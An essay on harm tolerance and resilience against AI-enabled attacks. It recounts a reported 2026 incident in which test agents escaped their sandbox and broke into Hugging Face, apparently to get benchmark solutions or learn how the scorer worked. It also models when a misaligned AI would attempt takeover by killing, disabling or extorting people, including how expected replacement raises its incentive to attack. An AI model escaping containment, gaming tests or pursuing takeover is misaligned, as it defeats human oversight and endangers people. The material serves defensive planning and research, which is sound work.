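# Resilience and harm tolerance as an alternative to preventing every AI-enabled attack

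## Preventing attacks, withstanding them and recovering from them

Harm tolerance is a strategy for living with dangerous AI systems. People who follow it assume that some attacks by AI, or with its help, will succeed, and focus on limiting the damage. The more familiar strategy is prevention, which means stopping attacks before they happen. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, companies restrict who may use the strongest systems, and governments test models before release. Harm-tolerance measures, such as a hospital's backup generator, matter only once an attack has succeeded.

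The policy literature mostly talks about resilience, and uses the word loosely. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, found it standing for an attribute of a society, a process and an outcome. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give it a more definite shape in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. They sort resilience measures by four functions:

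- Resistance lowers the likelihood or severity of a shock before it comes. Against cyberattacks, this includes requiring a second proof of identity at login.
- Absorption keeps critical functions running during the shock, for example by dividing a network so that operators can cut off the infected part.
- Recovery restores normal function, for example from backup copies that no network reaches.
- Adaptation changes the system so that the next shock does less, for example through incident reports that other operators learn from.

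Resilience here means the ability of a society or system to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. It is broader than harm tolerance because resisting harm includes ordinary prevention. For biological attacks, Bengio and colleagues list screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences as a form of resistance. Harm tolerance depends mainly on absorbing harm, recovering from it and adapting to it.

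### From capability to lasting damage

Discussions of this idea in AI policy usually start from the scheme in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper traces harm through five steps and describes what people can do just before each one. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people.

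| Step | In the spear-phishing case | What can act just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer builds a model that can write convincing messages | Not building the capability, or training the model to refuse |
| Diffusion | Criminals get access to the model | Releasing it in stages, or only through the developer's own servers |
| Use | A criminal automates messages to a defence company's staff | Avoidance: making staff names and addresses hard to find, credible punishment |
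| Initial harm | An employee falls for one and the criminal reaches secret files | Defence: staff training, warning tools, files that few people can open and only with a colleague's approval |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weak points | Remedy: false documents planted among the real ones, fewer reasons for skilled staff to go and work for the buyer |

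Measures at the first two steps change which AI capabilities exist and who has them. Bernardi and colleagues call the other three kinds adaptation, because they change the society around the AI rather than the AI itself. Harm tolerance belongs at the bottom of the table, where the attack is already under way or has begun to cause damage.

The paper's case for working on the lower rows is partly about cost. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As training gets cheaper, more actors can build a given capability, and some of them will leave out the safeguards. Small teams can also strip safeguards from models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. Restrictions also affect legitimate users, since a model that knows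 no virology is less useful to a medical student as well as to a bioterrorist. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to prevention. Whether it could ever replace prevention is in dispute.

This literature repeatedly draws analogies with climate policy and road safety. Governments cut emissions and also build flood defences, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion by one of the paper's authors, points out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of cars kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. Both analogies support the claim that societies can adapt to a hazard they can't remove. They are weaker guides to deliberate attacks, because attackers look for gaps in protection and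 floods and traffic don't.

An older source of the idea is *Searching for Safety* (1988) by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. It contrasts anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and blocks them beforehand, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and to learn from them. Anticipation suits dangers that people understand well. For other dangers, Wildavsky thought that guarding against guesses mostly wasted resources, and that general assets such as wealth, knowledge and spare capacity would protect people better against whatever happened. His argument relies on trial and error, which works only if people can recover from their errors and try again. They could not recover from a takeover, in which an AI holds power that humans can no longer take back. So harm tolerance can rely on Wildavsky's reasoning only if it keeps even the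 worst attacks recoverable.

### How much of this exists

Bengio and colleagues found hardly any research on how well resilience measures work against AI-related harm, and the examples they list come from cases that did not involve AI. Many of the measures are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated. Preparedness also varies widely between regions.

Funding for resilience is also small. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave out seed grants worth up to £4 million in total for projects that protect societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is one of several causes that money will support. By comparison, private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. Resilience funding is small partly because the benefits are spread across everyone, so any single company has little reason to pay for it.

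It is also unclear how a country would know it had done enough. Gandhi and colleagues tried out a set of indicators on Australia, covering its vulnerability, its capacity to cope immediately after a shock and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. They could identify gaps, for instance in stockpiles for health emergencies. But with no defined ideal and no comparable scores for other countries, they couldn't say whether Australia's overall resilience was adequate.

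Dependencies between systems make any such score even harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues recount that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept staff from getting to work.

### The attacker

The hardest case for harm tolerance is a misaligned attacker, an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and acts against human interests to reach them. In the scenario considered here, one capable system of this kind plans, adapts and picks its targets, and the people it attacks have defender AIs, which work for those trying to stop or limit the attack. If the attacker were so far ahead that neither people nor defender AIs could hinder it at all, there would be little point in comparing power grids or vaccine stores.

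Bernardi and colleagues discuss three threats: election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure by terrorists with AI tools, and a gradual handover of important decisions to AI, which could happen without anyone intending harm. None of them quite matches this one. The paper does note that when people lose control of an AI, there may be no human user. This affects the "use" row of the table because prison and fines mean little to an AI, so avoidance mostly means keeping accounts, money, machines and materials out of its reach. Doing so can also discourage an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its aim, which is known as deterrence by denial.

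Familiar threats are easier to plan for. Accidents and storms don't target spare equipment, and planners can use past storms to estimate how many spare transformers they need. Terrorists do choose targets, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest that they may be more willing than governments to attack infrastructure because they have less to fear from retaliation. But they usually have few people and little money or expertise. A hostile state has money and expertise, but others can threaten its territory, population and economy in return, and its operations can move only as fast as its staff can work.

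A capable misaligned AI could combine a state's skill with a terrorist's indifference to punishment. It could also run many copies of itself at once, each using what the others have found. Its main early weakness is that it needs computers and electricity, which people own and operate.

### July 2026

That description was mostly speculation until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its model GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent. The tests used agents, which are copies of a model that take actions on a computer by themselves. The company's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how some of these agents escaped their closed test environment and, between July 11 and July 13, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody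 had told them to do this, and OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. Their figures are approximate because they relied for much of the reading on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and because OpenAI could redact non-public information. Hugging Face's own reconstruction, quoted in Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), contains about 17,600 recovered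 actions over four and a half days.

OpenAI was slow to discover the attack by its own agents. An internal team had noticed agents messaging each other and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 a monitoring alert led responders to a test run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over an internal software server. The responders repaired it, testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. Meanwhile, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

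Hugging Face was faster, detecting the intrusion within days and disclosing it on July 16, when it still did not know whose AI was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI tools flagged the compromise and then reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. The defenders first tried commercial models for this analysis, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish incident responders from attackers and blocked them. They switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. This is a small example of a safeguard against misuse hindering recovery.

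The damage was small. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials that the company had to replace. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

This was not a success for resilience, because the agents only wanted to pass a test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were after the solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Either way, they had nothing to gain from breaking anything, though they had the means to do more. Within 13 hours of first running code on one machine, they had administrator-level access across several of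 Hugging Face's clusters, and OpenAI's report acknowledges that they had shown they could modify its computing infrastructure. It is unknown how Hugging Face would have fared against agents that wanted to destroy it or hold it to ransom.

The episode is also an imperfect model of the attacker described above. The agents got in each other's way. They ran on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could switch them off, although it found and shut down one more version of the research model on July 29, six days after its staff reported shutting down the whole family. OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards for the tests. In its own later experiments, the protections it puts around released products cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. The July attack is therefore weak evidence of how often released products would attack such infrastructure.

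It does show that a group of agents can conduct a long intrusion against a real company without human direction. The model that carried out most of the intrusion was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the staged releases and access rules in the table's "diffusion" row had no bearing on the outcome.

Opinion was moving towards resilience even before the details of the Hugging Face attack came out. The July 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made societal resilience a fourth research area beside risk assessment, development and control, on the ground that growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot". One of the independent investigators used the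 same phrase in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it might be the last warning. That worry makes sense for an AI that plans its attacks, since it would have good reason to stay quiet until it could do far more than copy four repositories.

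## How surviving an attack weakens the attacker

An AI that stays quiet until it is strong must still, once it acts, gain power that humans can't take back. Destruction alone does not achieve that. An attacker could get such power by force in roughly three ways: killing most people, disabling their ability to respond, or extorting their obedience. All three depend on leverage, meaning what the attacker can destroy, disable or extort.

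### Three routes to power by force

The best-known story about an AI killing most people is the bad ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and writes about defensive technology, quotes this ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). After covering prairies and icecaps with factories, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities. Once almost everyone is infected, it triggers the weapons with a chemical spray and sends drones after people in bunkers and submarines.

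That plan works only if the germs spread without raising an alarm, the spray reaches people, and the drones find the survivors. The AI must also be able to keep running afterwards. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things that an AI operating worldwide depends on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. People still keep most of these going, so an AI that killed them too early would lose its electricity.

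People are also hard to wipe out. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a literature review, found it unclear how plausible nuclear war or a pandemic is as a cause of extinction. But a deliberate attacker, unlike a pathogen, might search for survivors. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) calls this "agency risk" and points out that such an attacker can anticipate survival plans. An AI attacker may not even need to find everyone, because survivors weaken it only if they can still act against it. A hidden community with ten years of food but no way to reach a power station would preserve the human species while leaving the AI in charge.

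Disabling people's ability to respond requires less killing. An attacker might black out cities, cut communications and lock officials out of their own systems, then use the confusion to secure machines and power that nobody else can switch off. The attacker needs time to do this. Gruetzemacher describes a narrow window in which an AI has escaped but still relies on computers that people can identify. If electricity and phones return after two days instead of two months, the attacker has only two days to make itself independent of those computers. Some of the preparation is cheap. For example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

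Extortion works when people believe that refusing would be worse than obeying, which does not require mass death or a long blackout. The better people can withstand an attack, the less they lose by refusing.

### When an attempt pays

Whether an AI attacks at all depends on what it expects from attacking and from leaving things alone. Let V be the value to it of a successful takeover, F the value of a failed attempt and S the value of not trying. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pV + (1 − p)F on average. That beats S when

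p > (S − F) / (V − F).

With V = 100, S = 40 and F = 0, the threshold is 0.40. An attack with three steps, each 90% likely to work once the earlier ones have, has about a 0.73 chance of success, so the AI attacks. Suppose people's preparations force the AI to complete two more steps, each with a 70% chance of working, such as blacking out a region again after it has restarted and then destroying its medicine stores. The chance of success falls to about 0.36, and the AI does better by not trying, even though every step is still possible.

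Resilience deters by denial, which lowers p, the attacker's chance of success, whereas deterrence by punishment lowers F, the attacker's payoff if the attack fails. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the nuclear version of punishment, where the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails to disarm the other side. An AI has little to lose beyond being switched off, so people can't lower F very far.

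S is a bigger problem, because an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon with a better-aligned model gains little by waiting. If S is 5, the threshold drops to 0.05, and the five-step attack that was not worth trying becomes very attractive. To deter this AI, people would have to add eight steps to its attack instead of two.

| Attack | Value of not trying | Threshold | Chance of success | Does it attack? |
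|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps at 0.9 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.73 | Yes |
| The same, plus two steps at 0.7 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | No |
| The same five steps, AI expects replacement | 5 | 0.05 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Three steps at 0.9 plus eight at 0.7, AI expects replacement | 5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | No |

People disagree about how low S would be. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting takeover relies heavily on takeover being very easy. If success is well short of certain, the AI must also weigh how bad failure would be and how good its best peaceful alternative is. A reader replying to Carlsmith put the value of that alternative very close to zero, expecting almost no overlap between the AI's values and human ones and doubting that people could bind themselves to share with it. If the reader is right, the bottom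 half of the table applies.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses a simple model to show one way S becomes small. In the model, an AI earns one unit of reward per time step, values each later step 1% less than the one before, and faces a fixed chance of shutdown at every step. If that chance is 1%, never confronting people is worth about 50 units, and being safely in control is worth about 99. An AI sure of winning will therefore confront people unless doing so would reduce its reward by more than about 49 units.

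Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds. If it can fail, a failed attempt is worth zero, and the fight itself causes the AI no loss, then the AI prefers to attempt takeover once its chance of success exceeds a threshold of about 0.51. Raising the chance of shutdown to 10% per step lowers the value of not trying to about 9 and the threshold to roughly 0.09. So a high chance of being switched off regardless of its behaviour makes the AI more willing to attempt takeover. Shutting it down only if it attacks avoids this problem, because that lowers its chance of success (p) without changing the value of not trying (S).

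The multiplication in the table makes two assumptions that favor the defender. It treats the barriers as separate, though a single flaw might open several at once, and it gives the attacker one try at each step. If the attacker can attempt a 70% step twice without anyone noticing, its chance at that step rises to 91%, and the five-step attack is back up to 0.60. The agents that broke into Hugging Face made thousands of moves over several days, so they could fail many times and keep going. An extra step helps the defender most when someone notices a failed attempt and acts on it.

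### What a threat can extract

Extortion needs a different calculation, made from the victim's side. Let H be the threatened harm and q the chance that the attacker carries out the threat if the victim refuses. The average harm from refusing is then H × q, so it makes sense to yield only to demands that would do less harm than that. If H = 100 and q = 0.5, the victim would accept any demand whose harm is below 50. If preparations cut H to 20, that limit falls to 10.

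Giving up control of the government would be far worse for people than meeting most demands, say 80 on the same scale. If the attack would do 100 in harm, the attacker gets its way when people are more than 80% sure that it will strike, but if the attack would do only 20, the demand fails even when they are certain.

That matters because people may not be able to count on the attacker to be bluffing. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans can't. If an AI could bind itself to carry out its threats, q, the chance that it strikes if people refuse, would be close to 1, and people could only reduce the harm, H. People should also ask whether obeying would protect them. If there is a chance r that the attacker strikes even after they obey, obeying reduces the expected harm by only H × (q − r), so they have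 less reason to obey an attacker that can't show restraint.

Resilience also changes bargains in which nobody makes an explicit threat. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, in which two rational states that want to avoid the cost of war would split what they are disputing roughly in line with their military strength. A side with an 80% chance of winning could expect about 80% of it. If the other side's preparations halved that chance, the expected share would also halve.

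The hardest case for this reasoning is an attacker that demonstrates what it can do. Suppose an AI kills 1% of the world's population, more than 80 million people, and threatens to do it again unless the rest obey. If the attack raises people's estimate of q from 0.1 to 0.9, the most they would concede rises ninefold, even if the threatened harm is the same. The attacker may then be about to win, even though 99% survival is a remarkable success by the standards of disaster planning.

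After a society survives an attack, the remaining threat depends on how much harm a second one could do. If the first attack revealed the method and people can block it or withstand a repeat, most of the threat is gone. But if the attacker has several unrelated methods ready, surviving one gives little protection against the next.

### Would a likely partial failure be enough?

Buterin objects that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if other people also have strong AI, they can make a clean victory much less likely, even without winning outright themselves. A high chance of even partial failure would then strongly discourage "an AI that already occupies a powerful position in the world" from attacking.

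The argument depends on that sentence's description of the AI. An AI that already gets 80 out of 100 from the world as it is would need a better than 80% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile, and a few unreliable steps would push its chances below that. An AI awaiting replacement has no such position to protect. A partial failure also doesn't always matter to the attacker. Killing only 1% of people would be a bad failure for an AI that wanted everyone dead, but not for one that wanted obedience. So the claim is convincing for a powerful, patient AI that would have to destroy its opponents to gain more. Buterin calls his own arguments speculative, and they depend on preconditions, including that the AI can't hack every country's defences at once.

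Gruetzemacher starts from the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers situations where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". He argues that resilience can make regaining control possible, though still extremely costly, in situations where it would otherwise be impossible. For example, robots could have hardware that shuts them down unless human-controlled equipment regularly authorises them to keep working, and power stations could have a physical off switch that software can't bypass. Such measures are meant to remove the attacks that are sure to work, so that the AI would have to rely on uncertain ones, such as persuading people to help it.

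The possibility of recovery raises the threshold by making the prize less secure. Suppose people have an even chance of taking back control after a successful attack, which would leave the AI with nothing. The expected value of success drops from 100 to 50, and the threshold for the AI with S = 40 doubles from 0.40 to 0.80. The threshold for the AI with S = 5 also doubles, but only from 0.05 to 0.10, which hardly discourages it. Gruetzemacher similarly concedes that once the easiest routes to takeover are gone, systems that know they will soon be replaced "may take significant risks".

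His framework is conceptual, and nobody has tested it against an attacker. His term "extremely costly" covers outcomes as bad as an emergency shutdown of power and production, which would probably affect billions of people through lost medicine, food and water. He argues for stockpiles partly because leaders who expect people to survive a shutdown are more likely to order one, which also makes the prospect credible to the AI. A shutdown would still be much better than permanent loss of control, because people could rebuild.

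### Layers of defence, and ways round them

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a way to divide effort between stopping attacks and surviving them, using three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. If c, g and e are the chances that a given risk gets past each layer in turn, the chance of extinction is c × g × e.

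With c = 0.2, g = 0.5 and e = 0.1, their product is 1%. Halving any of the three brings it down to 0.5%, so it is useful to compare how many times a given sum of money could halve each number. A number close to 1 is usually hard to halve. Once a large asteroid has hit, for instance, little can keep the damage from becoming global, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food. Since the first improvements to any layer tend to be the cheapest, a large budget should be split across all three.

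The paper leaves out interactions between layers, which matter a great deal when the attacker can plan. Stored food doesn't change the chance of an asteroid strike, but an AI can consider g and e before it decides whether to attack, so c depends on them. In the worked example, two extra steps halve the chance of success and also reduce the chance of an attempt from certainty to zero. Against an AI with S = 5, the same two steps would only halve the risk. The model also covers only extinction. For takeover, e would have to be the chance that people never regain control.

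Layers of defence also only add up along a single route, and the attacker can pick another one. An argument known as the single domain theorem holds that if an attacker can beat the defence in just one domain, and winning there is sufficient for takeover, the whole defence fails however strong it is elsewhere. An AI could take over in a few steps by escaping, persuading someone to copy it onto a machine connected to weapons of mass destruction, firing once and threatening to fire again. Better power grids and fuller grain stores would not add any steps to that attack.

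If three routes offer chances of success of 0.36, 0.30 and 0.60, the attacker takes the third, and halving the first changes nothing. Deterrence needs every route to be below the threshold, which is hard for any country to achieve. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places would withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks, and finds nowhere on Earth that is resilient against all of them. Australia does well against the widest range but still depends on trade. Gruetzemacher calls for an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep control recoverable, but says it is unclear which organisation could manage such a project.

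The theorem is close to true by definition, because it counts only domains in which a win is sufficient for takeover. But preparation partly determines which domains those are. A national blackout might be sufficient in a country where water pumps, hospitals and phones all fail with the grid, but this is much less likely where regions can restart their own power. Harm tolerance can therefore reduce the number of domains in which one win is enough. It can do much less about nuclear weapons, because even a well-prepared country would lose a great many people, so the main defence is still to keep the AI away from the weapons.

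### An attacker that misjudges its odds

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows its chances of success, but current models are bad at estimating theirs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then had agents built on the same model judge whether each solution was correct. The GPT-5.2 Codex agents expected 73% of the solutions to be correct, but only 35% were. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5, 61% and 27%. On two sets of command-line tasks, *Blind Spots* (2026) found that every model tested overestimated its chances of success before starting, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

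Overconfidence also affects models' choices. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine coding contracts in a row. A model gained a dollar for each contract it completed and lost a dollar for each one it accepted and failed, and it could typically complete half of them. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, several models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, accepted fewer contracts and made more money, while others hardly changed.

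Even the smallest of those errors, 13 points, would lead the AI to launch the attack that people's preparations had made unattractive. The attack's real chance of success is 0.36, but the AI believes it is 0.49, which is above its threshold of 0.40, so it attacks and fails nearly two times in three. Barkan and colleagues think poor self-knowledge limits the present danger from misaligned models, which is reasonable for the chance of a successful takeover. But it weakens deterrence, because defences can't discourage an AI that doesn't realise how good they are. A failed attack may also kill many people, so measures against it need to limit harm even when they don't prevent an attempt.

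These results come from coding tasks, and an AI capable of planning a takeover might judge itself more accurately. Kaddour and colleagues cut overconfidence by up to 15 points by telling the reviewing agents to look for bugs, and an attacker could check its own plans the same way. But coding agents can draw on many earlier attempts by similar systems, whereas no AI has carried out a takeover that another could learn from.

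People could misjudge the odds as well. In *Will AI and humanity go to war*, Simon Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's theory to conflict with AI and argues that wars become more likely when the sides disagree about who would win. He expects such disagreement because AI abilities are hard to measure and both sides would use new kinds of weapons. Measuring those abilities better would help people judge the odds. Showing the AI how well people could withstand an attack is harder, since details that convince it to hold back could also help it find weaknesses in their defenses.

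### Three questions for any measure

Three questions bring out what a particular measure does to a misaligned attacker:

- What harm does it cap? The answer limits how much the attacker can extort, even if its threats are completely believable.
- What extra steps does it force? They count for more if the attacker can't retry them unnoticed.
- Which threats remain? A measure that closes one route may leave the attacker another that is just as good.

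A hospital's backup generator, for example, limits deaths from a power cut while its fuel lasts. To cause more deaths, an attacker would have to keep the power off for longer than that or also stop fuel deliveries. The generator does not help against a new virus or a threat to release one.

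## Redundancy against an adversary that chooses its targets

Redundancy means having more units than needed, so that a function continues when some are lost. For example, a hospital might keep three backup generators when one would be enough. Most harm-tolerance measures rely on redundancy somewhere, whether the units are generators, grain stores or copies of a database. Engineers know how to calculate how much redundancy helps against accidents, but the same calculation can be badly wrong against an attacker that picks its targets.

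### Accidents and shared causes

Suppose each of the three generators fails to start in 1% of power cuts. If the failures are independent, so that one failure makes the others no more likely, all three fail in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of power cuts, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 10% of each generator's failures come from something that hits all three at once, such as a contaminated fuel delivery. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher than the hospital's estimate for losing all three. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly separate units fail from one shared cause. A fourth generator would bring the independent figure down to one in a hundred million, but if it burns the same fuel, the chance of losing all four stays at about one in a thousand.

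Shared causes of this kind can make unrelated organisations fail at the same time. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. These organisations had separate staff and backup plans, but they had all installed the same product. Many of the machines couldn't restart normally, so someone had to go and fix them by hand.

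That was an accident, but an attacker who wants to cut the hospital's power will look for a weakness the generators share, such as the fuel tank or a flaw in their common controller. The 10% figure then no longer applies, because the attacker will exploit a shared weakness whenever it finds one. If it has an even chance of finding one, it has an even chance of disabling every generator, whether there are three or a hundred.

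Redundant systems are harder to defeat when their designs differ. If an attacker has an independent 50% chance of breaking each design and must break them all, each added design halves its chance of success, which is 12.5% with three designs, about 3% with five and about 0.1% with ten.

Those figures are optimistic, because they assume that the attacker's success against one design is unrelated to its success against the next. Defenders won't know how capable the attacker is. Suppose it is equally likely to be strong, breaking each design 90% of the time, or weak, breaking each 10% of the time. On average, it still breaks each design half the time. But it breaks all five about 30% of the time, about ten times as often as the simple formula predicts, because a strong attacker breaks most of the designs it tries. With ten designs, it still breaks all of them 17% of the time.

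### How many units have to survive

One working generator may be enough for a hospital, but a city needs most of its water pumps. Engineers describe both as k-of-n systems, which work as long as at least k of their n units do. The table gives the chance that a five-unit system fails because of accidents, and the chance that it fails against an attacker that can try every unit.

| Units needed | Units the attacker must break | Accidents (each unit fails 1% of the time) | Five different designs (attacker breaks each half the time) | Five identical units (attacker finds the shared flaw half the time) |
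|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 3% | 50% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 1 in 20 million | 19% | 50% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 81% | 50% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 in 20 | 97% | 50% |

Using different designs helps a great deal when one or two survivors are enough. It makes no difference when three must survive, and it makes things worse when four or five must, because each extra design gives the attacker another chance to find a weak one. So a system needs enough spare capacity before varied designs can protect it.

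Engineers call the top and bottom rows parallel and series systems. A parallel system works if any one unit works, while a series system needs all of them. *Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values* (Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani, 2005) combines reliability analysis with game theory to work out where a defender should spend money in each. In a series system, the defender should spend until an attack on any component would do the same expected damage. Suppose a town would black out if any one of three substations failed, and attacks on them would succeed 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Money spent on the second or third is wasted until the first is down to 30%, because the attacker will still choose the first. In a parallel system the attacker has to defeat every unit, so halving its chance against any one of them halves its overall chance, and the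 defender can start with whichever is cheapest to protect.

An attacker, unlike a flood, responds to what people do. Bier and Abhichandani (2012) therefore conclude in *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems* that managing the risk of an attack requires game theory rather than ordinary decision theory.

### Finding the worst combination

Real infrastructure is rarely purely series or purely parallel. Electricity can reach a town by several routes, and cutting one line pushes more current through the others. Grid operators plan for accidents with the N−1 rule, under which the grid must still meet all demand after losing any single component. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle et al., 2006) reports that an operator may check this by calculation thousands of times a day.

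The N−1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one component, is sensible protection against lightning. On a test grid with 69 power lines, it means checking 69 line failures. An attacker that can cut four lines at once can choose from almost 865,000 sets of four, and a grid that passes all 69 checks may still collapse under the worst of them.

Attacker-defender models look for that worst set. The attacker moves first and picks a set of components to destroy, *x*, within a limited budget. The operator then runs whatever is left in the cheapest way it can, *y*, rerouting power and cutting off customers only where it must. The model searches for the attack that leaves the operator's best response as costly as possible:

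max over *x* of [ min over *y* of cost(*x*, *y*) ]

The model assumes that the attacker knows the system perfectly. Brown and colleagues consider that a strong assumption but a prudent one, since an attacker that knows less can't do more damage than the model predicts. They also had military students plan attacks using only public information. The students often found everything they needed, which made the assumption seem less far-fetched.

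Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, modeled an attacker choosing targets on a standard test grid that supplies 2,850 megawatts. The attack that cut off the most power at once, 48% of demand, did less harm than one that cut off 44%, because the second wrecked transformers, which they assumed would take 32 days to repair or replace, against three days for a power line. When they counted repair time, the worst attack they found left about 558,000 megawatt-hours of demand unmet, as much as the whole grid uses in eight days. They then treated the two most important substations as indestructible. The worst remaining attack still left about 272,000 megawatt-hours unmet, because the attacker moved on to the next-best targets.

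Defending the obvious targets can also be a mistake. Brown and colleagues let an attacker cut four lines on their 69-line grid while the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost about $915,000 an hour. Protecting the best set of eight lines reduces that to $421,000, and the set includes only two of the four lines cut in the original attack. Protecting all four of those lines and then choosing the best four others reduces it only to $538,000, which is 28% higher, because half the protection goes to lines chosen from the worst attack on an unprotected grid.

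Some systems are much easier to protect than others. In a model of part of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, Brown and colleagues found that destroying two components, the storage sites, stopped all output. With a small backbone of facilities protected, an attacker had to destroy at least seven others to halve output. Efficient supply chains are fragile because firms that remove every surplus route can end up with networks in which any break cuts someone off.

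These models need adapting for a misaligned AI. Salmeron and colleagues left out cyberattacks and assumed that the grid's control system, which an AI would probably attack first, was already secure. They also ignored the cascading failures that can follow an attack, and their search method could miss worse attacks than the ones it found. The attacker's budget needs to change too. Brown and colleagues thought that planning for ten simultaneous strikes on substations in one region might be suitably cautious, because terrorists need people on the ground. A cyberattack doesn't need them, and an AI could strike 200 substations at once through a flaw in their controllers. So a better budget for an AI is the number of different flaws it can find, with all the units that share a flaw counted as one target.

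### Separate makers, similar mistakes

That makes it important to know whether designs from different makers have different flaws. The classic test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). At the time, some safety engineers favoured having separate teams write the same program and using the majority result, which would override any one team's mistake. An Airbus airliner already compared two separately written programs for part of its wing controls.

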